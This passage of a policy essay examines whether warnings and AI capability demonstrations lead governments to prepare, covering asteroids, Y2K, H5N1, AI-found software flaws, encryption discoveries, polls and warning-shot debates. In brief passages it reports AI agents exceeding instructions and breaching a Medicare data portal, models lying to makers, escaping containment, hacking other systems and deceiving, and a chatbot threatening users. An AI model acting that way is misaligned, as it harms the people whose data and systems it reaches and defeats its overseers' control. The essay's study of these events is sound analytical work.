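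People who study such cases tend to propose similar lists of what a warning needs. The table shows which of six common conditions were met by four warnings that moved policy and five that moved little. "Entrepreneur" here means someone with enough authority to force a decision at the time, since nearly every danger has an expert who has worried about it for years. The entries are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several.

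| Warning | Ready remedy | Low cost | No organised loser | Clear cause | Institution able to act | Entrepreneur with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moved policy** | | | | | | |
| Ozone hole, 1987 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Year 2000 problem, 1998 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H5N1, 2005 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
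| **Moved little** | | | | | | |
| Military computer test, 1972 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Asteroids, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| H5N1 in cattle, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether a warning leads to action seems to depend less on cost than on who pays and whether they have their own reason to do so. The Year 2000 repairs were enormously expensive, but companies made them because their own payrolls would otherwise have failed. In 1995, NASA turned down an asteroid survey that was cheap for the country but not for the astronomers who shared its budget.

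A lack of organised opposition does not explain why some warnings changed policy either. Nobody lobbied against buses for New Orleans or masks for the stockpile, and the government still failed to provide them. The ozone treaty had powerful opponents but succeeded after the most important one changed sides. Opposition can block a policy, but preparation more often fails because nobody cares enough to fight for it.

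A clear cause hardly separates the successes from the failures, because every failure in the table had one. In the ozone case, governments acted before they knew what had caused the hole, though they had a good theory about CFCs. A ready remedy separates the groups better. Every success started with at least a workable proposal, whereas the 1972 computer test left experts unsure what to do. But most of the failures had a remedy too, so having one is not enough.

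The two best-supported conditions are an institution able to act and a person in a position to make it act, and all four successes had both. The asteroid cases are the most useful comparison because NASA, the danger and the basic remedy were the same in 1995 and 1998. But the survey had lost its champions in Congress by the time the 1995 plan arrived, and it had a new one by 1998. Capable people worked on Hurricane Pam, but responsibility was divided among the city, the state and FEMA, and none of those people could commit all three.

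Even this comparison doesn't isolate one cause, because between 1995 and 1998 cameras also improved, NASA adopted a new goal, and the press reported a false alarm. The successful warnings often had a second event, like that false alarm, to revive attention. Katrina revived attention to bird flu, and the intrusions of 1998 did the same for the Pentagon's 1997 exercise. But a second event doesn't guarantee success. Hurricane Ivan came two months after the Pam exercise and helped only with the roads.

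Another problem with the entrepreneurs is that the successful ones are easier to find. Historians write about the congressman whose survey went ahead and rarely about an equally determined one whose bill died in committee. A closer look at the failures might find people with just as much authority and energy. The judgement that an institution was "able to act" has the same weakness, because the best evidence for it is that the institution acted.

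Chance could also easily produce a pattern like this. Suppose none of the six conditions made any difference and each was present in half of all cases. The probability that a particular condition would appear in all four successes is 1/2⁴, or 1 in 16. The probability that at least one of the six would is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32%. The cases are also not independent, since two concern the same asteroids and two concern the same virus.

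A better test would start with the warnings instead of the outcomes. A researcher could take every government exercise or official risk report from, say, the 1990s, record which conditions were present when each was issued or held, and check what had changed five years later, whether or not a disaster followed. Bussell's comparison of thirteen countries is a step in this direction because it includes governments that prepared badly. But it covers floods, droughts and cyclones, which people in most of those countries had already learned to fear.

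## What AI capability demonstrations have moved so far

AI companies routinely test whether their models can do something dangerous and publish some of the results. These companies also sell the models, which gives their audience the same reason for doubt that Congress had when the NSA exposed weak computers. Several policies have nevertheless followed demonstrations of what AI can do. Most of these policies are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell which will last.

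### ChatGPT and the safety institutes

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It had about 100 million users within two months. Officials and voters could now try a technology that most of them had only heard about, though OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT as a warning and it showed nothing very dangerous. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

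Other people explained why ChatGPT might be a warning. In March 2023 thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That November, at a British summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a non-binding declaration that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test new models.

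ChatGPT probably explains why governments acted when they did, since specialists had been giving similar warnings for years without prompting a summit. It also led negotiators to write much fuller rules for general-purpose models into the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Only some of the results have lasted. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute the next month, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both new names dropped the word "safety". The British institute was still testing the newest models in 2026, as Anthony Downs would have expected of an agency created during an alarm.

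### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model's skill at hacking as the reason. In a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

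One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

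Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

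Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, but outsiders could check part of Anthropic's account. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had confirmed the flaws by repairing them. For many flaws not yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that reveals nothing about a document but lets people verify later that it existed on that date. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, published on the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for restricting the model.

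In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better Mythos was in practice at finding them. Anthropic's most quoted claim, that Mythos had found thousands of flaws, was therefore about the ability with weaker independent evidence. The estimate also suggests that the restriction could gain time until about November, when other developers would reach the same level if they stayed on the trend. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

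### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs were much slower. In November the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That is a repair rate of about 4%, though some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger.

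Rich companies can keep up with security flaws better than volunteers who maintain small programs in the evenings. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source groups was small compared with the $100 million in credits for running a model that would create more work for them.

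It is hard to say whether this preparation came before the harm. Criminals were already using AI to break into computers, and in 2025 and 2026 they used AI coding tools to steal private data from nine Mexican government agencies. The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. This damage is far smaller than the collapse of banks or power grids that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

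The effect of Mythos on government policy is less clear than its effect on Anthropic. The company discussed the model with American officials from the start and worked with them before expanding the programme. In Britain, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, warned in November that he expected AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The agency called for urgent investment because "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed. Neither the American cooperation nor the British advice obliged a company to test a model or hold one back.

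Mythos clearly changed policy, but mainly at the company that built it. Anthropic had the evidence, the authority and the remedy, so it did not have to persuade anyone else. It can end the arrangement just as easily. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. In October it instead merged Glasswing into a larger programme of its own, with three levels of access for security professionals it has approved.

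### Two discoveries about encryption

Most secure connections on the internet rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest systems, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. A large quantum computer could solve such problems, though nobody has built one. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore adopted replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The two main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

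AI models began to produce notable results in cryptanalysis in the summer of 2026. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview broke two test keys of HAWK, a signature system that NIST was considering, in a few hours on a single server. Mythos Preview also beat a 2013 record for the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard method of encrypting stored data. Neither result threatened a system in use. The AES attack covered only 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling and required 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

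On 30 November Anthropic published several papers about lattices. The main result was a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption faster. Both NIST standards use them. The number of steps the attack needs grows much more slowly with *n*, the size of each structured part, than experts had expected. Leaving out constants, if an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent. The new attack takes roughly *n* to the power log *n*, or 2 to the power (log *n*)² with base-2 logarithms, so the same doubling raises the exponent only from 64 to 81.

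The constants make an enormous difference, though. Anthropic had shown its results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside specialists. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, so the older attacks are still better. The standards also gain strength by adding more parts while *n* stays fixed at 256, so they do not grow in the way that favours the new attack. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue switching to the standards, because a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far less effort. Other results in the papers strengthened the case for encryption based on unstructured lattices.

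A second warning came two days later, on 2 December, when the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told the operators of military and classified systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

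On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that the discovery the agencies had referred to was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice research, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Many people had assumed that the agencies meant the papers recently in the news, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's push as following Anthropic's research.

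In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in current encryption while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the American government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new standards. The companies have not revealed which systems are affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when.

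The confusion could have done harm because the published papers are about the new encryption, while the secret discoveries are about the old. Someone who mixed them up might have concluded that the replacement was broken and delayed the switch that officials wanted. Without details, people speculated online that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still recommended switching to the new encryption quickly.

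### The clearest case so far?

The encryption warning shares most of the features of past successful warnings. The remedy was ready, the NSA could give orders to the owners of the most sensitive systems, and better encryption harms hardly anyone except those who want to read other people's messages. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that agencies from three countries and eight technology companies backed the call. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA. As with the Year 2000 repairs, organisations must find every place where they use the old method, but this time nobody knows when it will fail.

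The government had, however, already been speeding up the switch for another reason.

| Date | Step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A presidential memorandum sets a target of 2035 | Quantum computers |
| 22 June 2026 | President Trump sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for agencies' most important systems | Quantum computers |
| October 2026 | NIST publishes its transition plan | Quantum computers |
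| 2 December 2026 | The NSA tells operators of national security systems to accelerate | AI discoveries and quantum computers |
| 3 December 2026 | NIST urges all organisations to accelerate | Advances in AI and quantum computing |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to switch their own systems by mid-2027 | AI discoveries |

The June order made the largest change to the government's timetable. According to The Hacker News (2026), the order's deadlines are the end of 2030 for exchanging keys and the end of 2031 for signatures, four to five years earlier than before. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the order's stated purpose was to stop adversaries from using quantum computers to read sensitive data. NIST's October plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), also focuses on quantum computers. Even the NSA's advice came 30 days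 before an existing rule would require all new purchases for national security systems to resist quantum attacks.

Quantum computers are enough to explain the June order, and the simplest reading is that AI added urgency to a policy already under way. Officials might still have known about the AI discoveries when they drafted the order and kept quiet about them. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because the companies date the discoveries only to "recent months".

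The December announcements included calls to move faster but did not change the legal deadlines. The two companies made the firmest new commitment. They had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) also wants cryptographers to reconsider their projections given what AI can now do, which could eventually lead to earlier deadlines for everyone.

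Nobody has reported an attack that used the new discoveries, but adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If they succeed, part of the damage will have happened before the warning, and switching encryption now cannot protect those messages. Even so, this is the clearest case so far of governments preparing for a danger that AI revealed before the danger caused large-scale harm. Mythos caused a bigger change at one company, but attackers were already using AI to exploit software when Anthropic announced it.

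This demonstration was also private, like the Pentagon's 1997 exercise. Most people have to take the discoveries on trust, but American and British officials have vouched for them, and neither company can win customers by describing a weakness it refuses to explain. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) lists Google, which competes with both, among the companies that supported the government's call.

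Preparations have focused on the encryption, with little directed at the AI. Governments responded to the 2011 ferret experiments by writing rules for the researchers, and bought no vaccine. This time officials told everyone to replace the vulnerable systems, while the companies set their own limits on the models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from developing new attacks on widely used encryption. They also argued that restricting legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits both companies, which do this research themselves.

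### Famous proofs and no policy

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 suggest that an impressive AI demonstration is not enough to move governments. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had gone unproved since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found the proof with Claude. Computers had checked both proofs line by line, so nobody needed to trust the companies. The news came suddenly and reached officials and the public at the same time.

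No prominent policymaker seems to have cited either proof as a reason for a law or an order. The American agencies came closest in their 2 December statement, when they wrote that AI's "problem-solving capabilities" have "real implications" for digital security (quoted by Matishak and Martin). Officials became interested in AI's mathematical ability when it threatened something they were responsible for.

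Mathematics that looks safe to people outside the field can still be dangerous. CIRG mentions that researchers had recently made slight improvements to attacks on structured lattices by using another OpenAI result, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in pure theory about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. The discoveries about encryption came with a list of things to do, whereas a minister could not use a proof about prime numbers to decide which systems to replace.

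### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was preparing a response, which Information Age described in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

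This was an actual breach rather than a test, which makes it a small near miss with some harm. It resembles the 1998 intrusions into Pentagon computers that followed the NSA's exercise. Experts had warned for years that agents might exceed their instructions, and here one had entered a system holding the public's data. The cause of the government's reaction is unusually clear because officials named the incident. The three months of silence may have angered them as much as the breach did. If so, new rules are more likely to cover incident reporting than to limit what agents can do.

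Plans for a crackdown are still only plans, and a government's anger in November is weak evidence about its laws the following year.

### Working backwards from policy

Starting with demonstrations and looking for the policies they influenced overstates their importance, because it leaves out policies that had other causes. Three decisions from the second half of 2026 are a useful check on this bias.

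Illinois adopted a law in July that will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos three months earlier may have won the law some votes, but the law follows an older model. Apart from the audits, it resembles laws that California and New York passed in 2025, and audits are not a specific answer to hacking.

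*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind the California law. It came from a group of academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The report argued that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm, and that governments can likewise act on good evidence about AI before a disaster. Its evidence included the companies' own tests, which showed rising ability in dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Those tests were more like the indicators that Rob DeLeo studies than a focusing event, because no single result stood out but the trend was worrying.

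The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, justified his AI plans with a forecast. In a statement of 30 November titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants other countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight and the disclosure of risks. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British law, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. This is anticipatory policy in DeLeo's sense, though so far it consists only of the new cabinet committee and the aim of an international agreement.

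On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would spend the time on security and alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

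There is no reason to think Amodei was hiding an accident. Anthropic must already have known about the weaknesses in current encryption, because the government announced them two days later, after working with the company on what to disclose. A company whose unreleased model can find such weaknesses has an obvious reason to improve its security, even if nothing has gone wrong. The delay looks like a response to accumulating test results, most of which the public had not seen.

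The pause has little practical effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues, and other companies have not stopped. But the company gave up some of its lead to prevent a harm that had not yet happened, which is unusual in any industry.

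### What the public thinks

Politicians who want to act on AI have public opinion on their side. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, 64% thought development was too fast, including majorities in both parties, and only 8% thought it was too slow.

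These polls cannot show which events caused the concern. Both came before the encryption warning, and people also dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, such as fear of losing their jobs. In Pew's polls, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release, then barely moved over the next two years, standing at 50% in 2025. AI improved enormously over those two years, so public concern does not simply rise with each new ability.

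*The AI expectations gap*, a survey that Anthropic published on 16 October, suggests one reason. In August, the company asked its staff and a sample of American adults the same questions, and the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Anthropic's staff are not neutral, since they have a stake in the company's success, and they also see models that nobody else does. Still, the public seems to have a fairly accurate picture of what AI can do today and to disagree with the people building it mainly about what comes next.

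## Whether AI demonstrations could prompt preparation in time

If the public and the people building AI disagree mainly about what comes next, a vivid demonstration might change more minds than another forecast. Many people who worry about AI are hoping for one. They expect that governments will prepare once they have seen what an advanced system can do, and that they will do so before it causes large-scale harm. The argument has five premises:

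- Officials and the public will notice the demonstration and believe it.
- They will see it as a sign of danger.
- They will trace the danger to advanced AI, and not only to whoever used it.
- The demonstration will come early enough for them to act.
- Someone will have a remedy ready.

All five conditions have to be true of the same demonstration. If each had a 70% chance, a figure invented for illustration, and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But AI companies publish many demonstrations. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵, or about 60%. The attempts are not independent, though, because seeing one warning can help people understand the next or lead them to ignore it.

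### Getting used to the signs

Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the general response was indifference, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. People could dismiss each incident because the test was artificial, the model misbehaved only some of the time, or it may have been playing a role. By the time a model makes a more competent attempt, people are used to such reports.

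The same page argues that warning signs need not grow in proportion to the danger. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so people may see nothing plainly frightening until it is too late. Others are more hopeful. Because companies replace their models often and the models' abilities are uneven, a model might attempt something dangerous before it is capable enough to succeed.

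Something like this happened in 2026 in the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception.

Some critics say the term "warning shot" is circular. People promise to take a danger seriously after a warning shot, but they call an event a warning shot only if it has convinced them. Anyone unconvinced can dismiss the event as a minor bug the company has already fixed. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened its users. It could not carry out the threats, so people set them to music and shared them as jokes.

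This is a strong objection to predictions that a warning shot will persuade people. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a way around it. Demonstrations could be designed for particular audiences, such as politicians or military commanders, who would agree beforehand that a successful result would mean that "something needed to be done". This would make the result harder to explain away. But such promises bind only the people who make them, and a cause can lose those people quickly, as the asteroid survey lost its champions in Congress within a year of the comet.

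Steady progress can also make a large advance hard to notice. The essay *Warning shots* compares the public to a spectator beside a racetrack, who cannot tell a car going 150 miles an hour from one going 400. ChatGPT was easy to notice because most people had never seen anything like it, whereas each later model has looked like a better version of the last. This fits American polls, in which concern about AI jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. The essay adds that people fear many different things from AI, from unemployment to extinction, so no single event relates to all of these fears.

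Surprise at what AI can do seems to increase support for regulation. In a pilot experiment with AI agents that expressed opinions, *Shaping Opinion* (2026) found that participants who were surprised an AI could maintain an ideological position wanted stricter laws than the others did. The gap was 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate difference. Surprise was not randomly assigned, so the surprised participants may have differed in other ways. Ignorance of AI probably does not explain the gap, because the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger rules, found that Americans who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to support regulation.

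The public cannot be surprised by models it never sees, such as the unreleased ones that found the weaknesses in current encryption. Before people can try a model, its developers add safeguards that hide its most alarming abilities.

### A danger or an opportunity

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans already knew that the Soviets had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile, but the satellite made them feel the threat. Within a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put billions of dollars into education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. *Warning shots* uses Sputnik as its main example of an event that spurred a country to act, but acknowledges that it led to a race rather than restraint.

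The same AI demonstration could easily support both more caution and more AI development. Investors may see a product, and generals may see a weapon that a rival could get first. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies ask for permission to hurry ahead with a better AI for defending against pandemics. After Anthropic disrupted a largely automated hacking campaign in 2025, it similarly argued that the abilities the attackers had misused also made its models crucial for defence. That is partly true, since a software flaw stays fixed after someone repairs it.

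Experiments offer some evidence about which reaction is more likely. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. They gave participants three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing texts and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI.

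People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to consider AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They were no more worried about their own jobs but were more supportive of government retraining programmes, which suggests that they expected AI to cause trouble for other people.

This is the best direct test of what happens when people see for themselves what AI can do, but the AI in it did something helpful. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* cautions that workers may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful. That may be happening, since Ford (2026) found that heavier AI users saw more risk to their own jobs, though this is only a correlation.

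*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found in experiments that Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were significantly more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Support was already high among those who had not read about them, at 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats. A demonstration of hacking or deception would therefore probably build more support for regulation than a demonstration of general ability. But most people encounter AI as a helpful tool every day and read about its dangers only occasionally.

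Outside experiments, people generally became more cautious about AI after ChatGPT's release. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland before the release and 1,488 afterwards. Respondents were less willing to accept AI in important decisions in the second survey, though two surveys cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events in between. Experience of AI alone may do little to change people's views. In an experiment with more than 1,500 American online workers, having an algorithm rather than a human as a boss made no detectable difference to their support for using AI in public policy.

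### Making a distant danger feel close

A story can sometimes substitute for experience. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives in a future where a distant risk had come true. The two risks concerned cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites. Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading a standard short story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

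The effect on policy views was much less even. Support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher than with the standard story, but support for science funding was only 0.16 higher. Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, the gain for science funding was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Making a danger feel real is therefore not enough to get people to support a particular policy. Neither subject was the danger of AI, so the effect might be larger or smaller there.

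Stories also get legislators' attention. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes a field experiment in which researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information and some received a basic email about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for an online seminar. According to The Living Library's account of the study, a story increased engagement by 30% over the basic email, about as much as expert information did.

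LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that legislators of either party found arguments about competitiveness and about ethical harm equally engaging. One of the stories was about competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. This supports the Sputnik objection, because a vivid story about AI can interest a legislator in speeding it up as easily as in slowing it down. Legislators who click on a story also may not vote for the policy it supports.

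Extinction seems to be a poor opening for a warning about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk motivated them least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children motivated them most. In July and August 2026, Engagious had conservative and liberal focus groups rate messages by dial as they listened. The most persuasive message began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then described future catastrophes, with the incident linking harms people already knew about to ones they found hard to imagine. But focus groups are small, and none of these studies showed officials a dangerous ability and then tracked their votes.

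### Who gets the blame

One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines a hospital AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to reduce suffering and costs. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power failure and another a faulty update, while a grieving family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

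In 2026, a group of researchers who want to halt superintelligence proposed a more systematic framework for judging whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. Under this framework, the event must be likely to happen, come early enough, be vivid, sudden and unexpected, make people blame AI, and turn them against further development. A good response must also be available. The researchers graded five kinds of event as a pass, a fail or uncertain on each condition except the last, which depends little on the event. The table summarises their reasoning.

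| Event | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped to cause | Vivid, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI, and people would want AI's help against the disease |
| AI in military command | Already in use | Mostly secret and gradual, and armed forces find it useful |
| Armed robots used against crowds | Very vivid | Arrives in small steps, and people may blame the police or the manufacturer |
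| Drones running software written by AI | Could alarm military officials | Likely to attract more investment |
| An AI-assisted attack on essential services | Vivid, and AI will probably be involved | Such attacks are familiar, and people may blame the attacker |

The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an appropriate response, so governments should act now. Some of their examples are persuasive. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to find out whether a chatbot had helped to design a virus. A company might find the relevant conversations in its records, unless it had deleted them, but it might prefer not to disclose them.

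Planned demonstrations avoid much of the confusion about AI's role that can follow a disaster. When Anthropic announced Mythos, nobody had to work out which AI had found the flaws. The encryption warning of December 2026 was also clearly about AI, and few people outside the companies expected it. It falls short mainly because almost nobody can picture a broken mathematical assumption, and because it led people to replace the encryption rather than turn against AI.

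That would make the encryption warning a failure by the framework's standard. This standard is too strict for judging whether demonstrations can prompt preparation, since better encryption is preparation even if AI development continues, though it is fair for people who think only a halt can prevent the worst outcome.

People can still blame too narrow a cause when everyone knows that AI was involved. The Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal, but it could decide that the problem was one company's conduct or slow reporting. When someone tricks a model into giving dangerous advice, its maker can easily defend itself by saying that the user broke the rules. It is easier to blame somebody else when more steps separate the model from the harm.

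### Counting the months

Even a warning that people understand may come too late. The table gives the number of months between an early signal and a serious government commitment in the three main historical cases. The last column divides that delay by seven months, Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos was ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The result is how many advances of that size would fit into the delay if the trend continued.

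| Case | Signal | Commitment | Months | Mythos-sized advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Comet hits Jupiter, July 1994 | NASA funds its search goal, May 1998 | 46 | 6.6 |
| Year 2000 problem | Moynihan's letter, 31 July 1996 | President's council, February 1998 | 18 | 2.6 |
| H5N1 | The virus returns, 2003 | First pandemic funding law, December 2005 | 24 to 35 | 3.4 to 5 |

New models come out even faster than this suggests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released a public model of the same class only nine weeks later. The Year 2000 delay was almost nine times as long. Australia's government took longer than nine weeks just to learn about the breach of its Medicare portal.

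The starting dates are debatable, and earlier ones make governments look slower. The H5N1 response took about eight years if counted from the 1997 Hong Kong outbreak. Commitments also take time to carry out, and NASA did not reach its search goal until the end of 2010.

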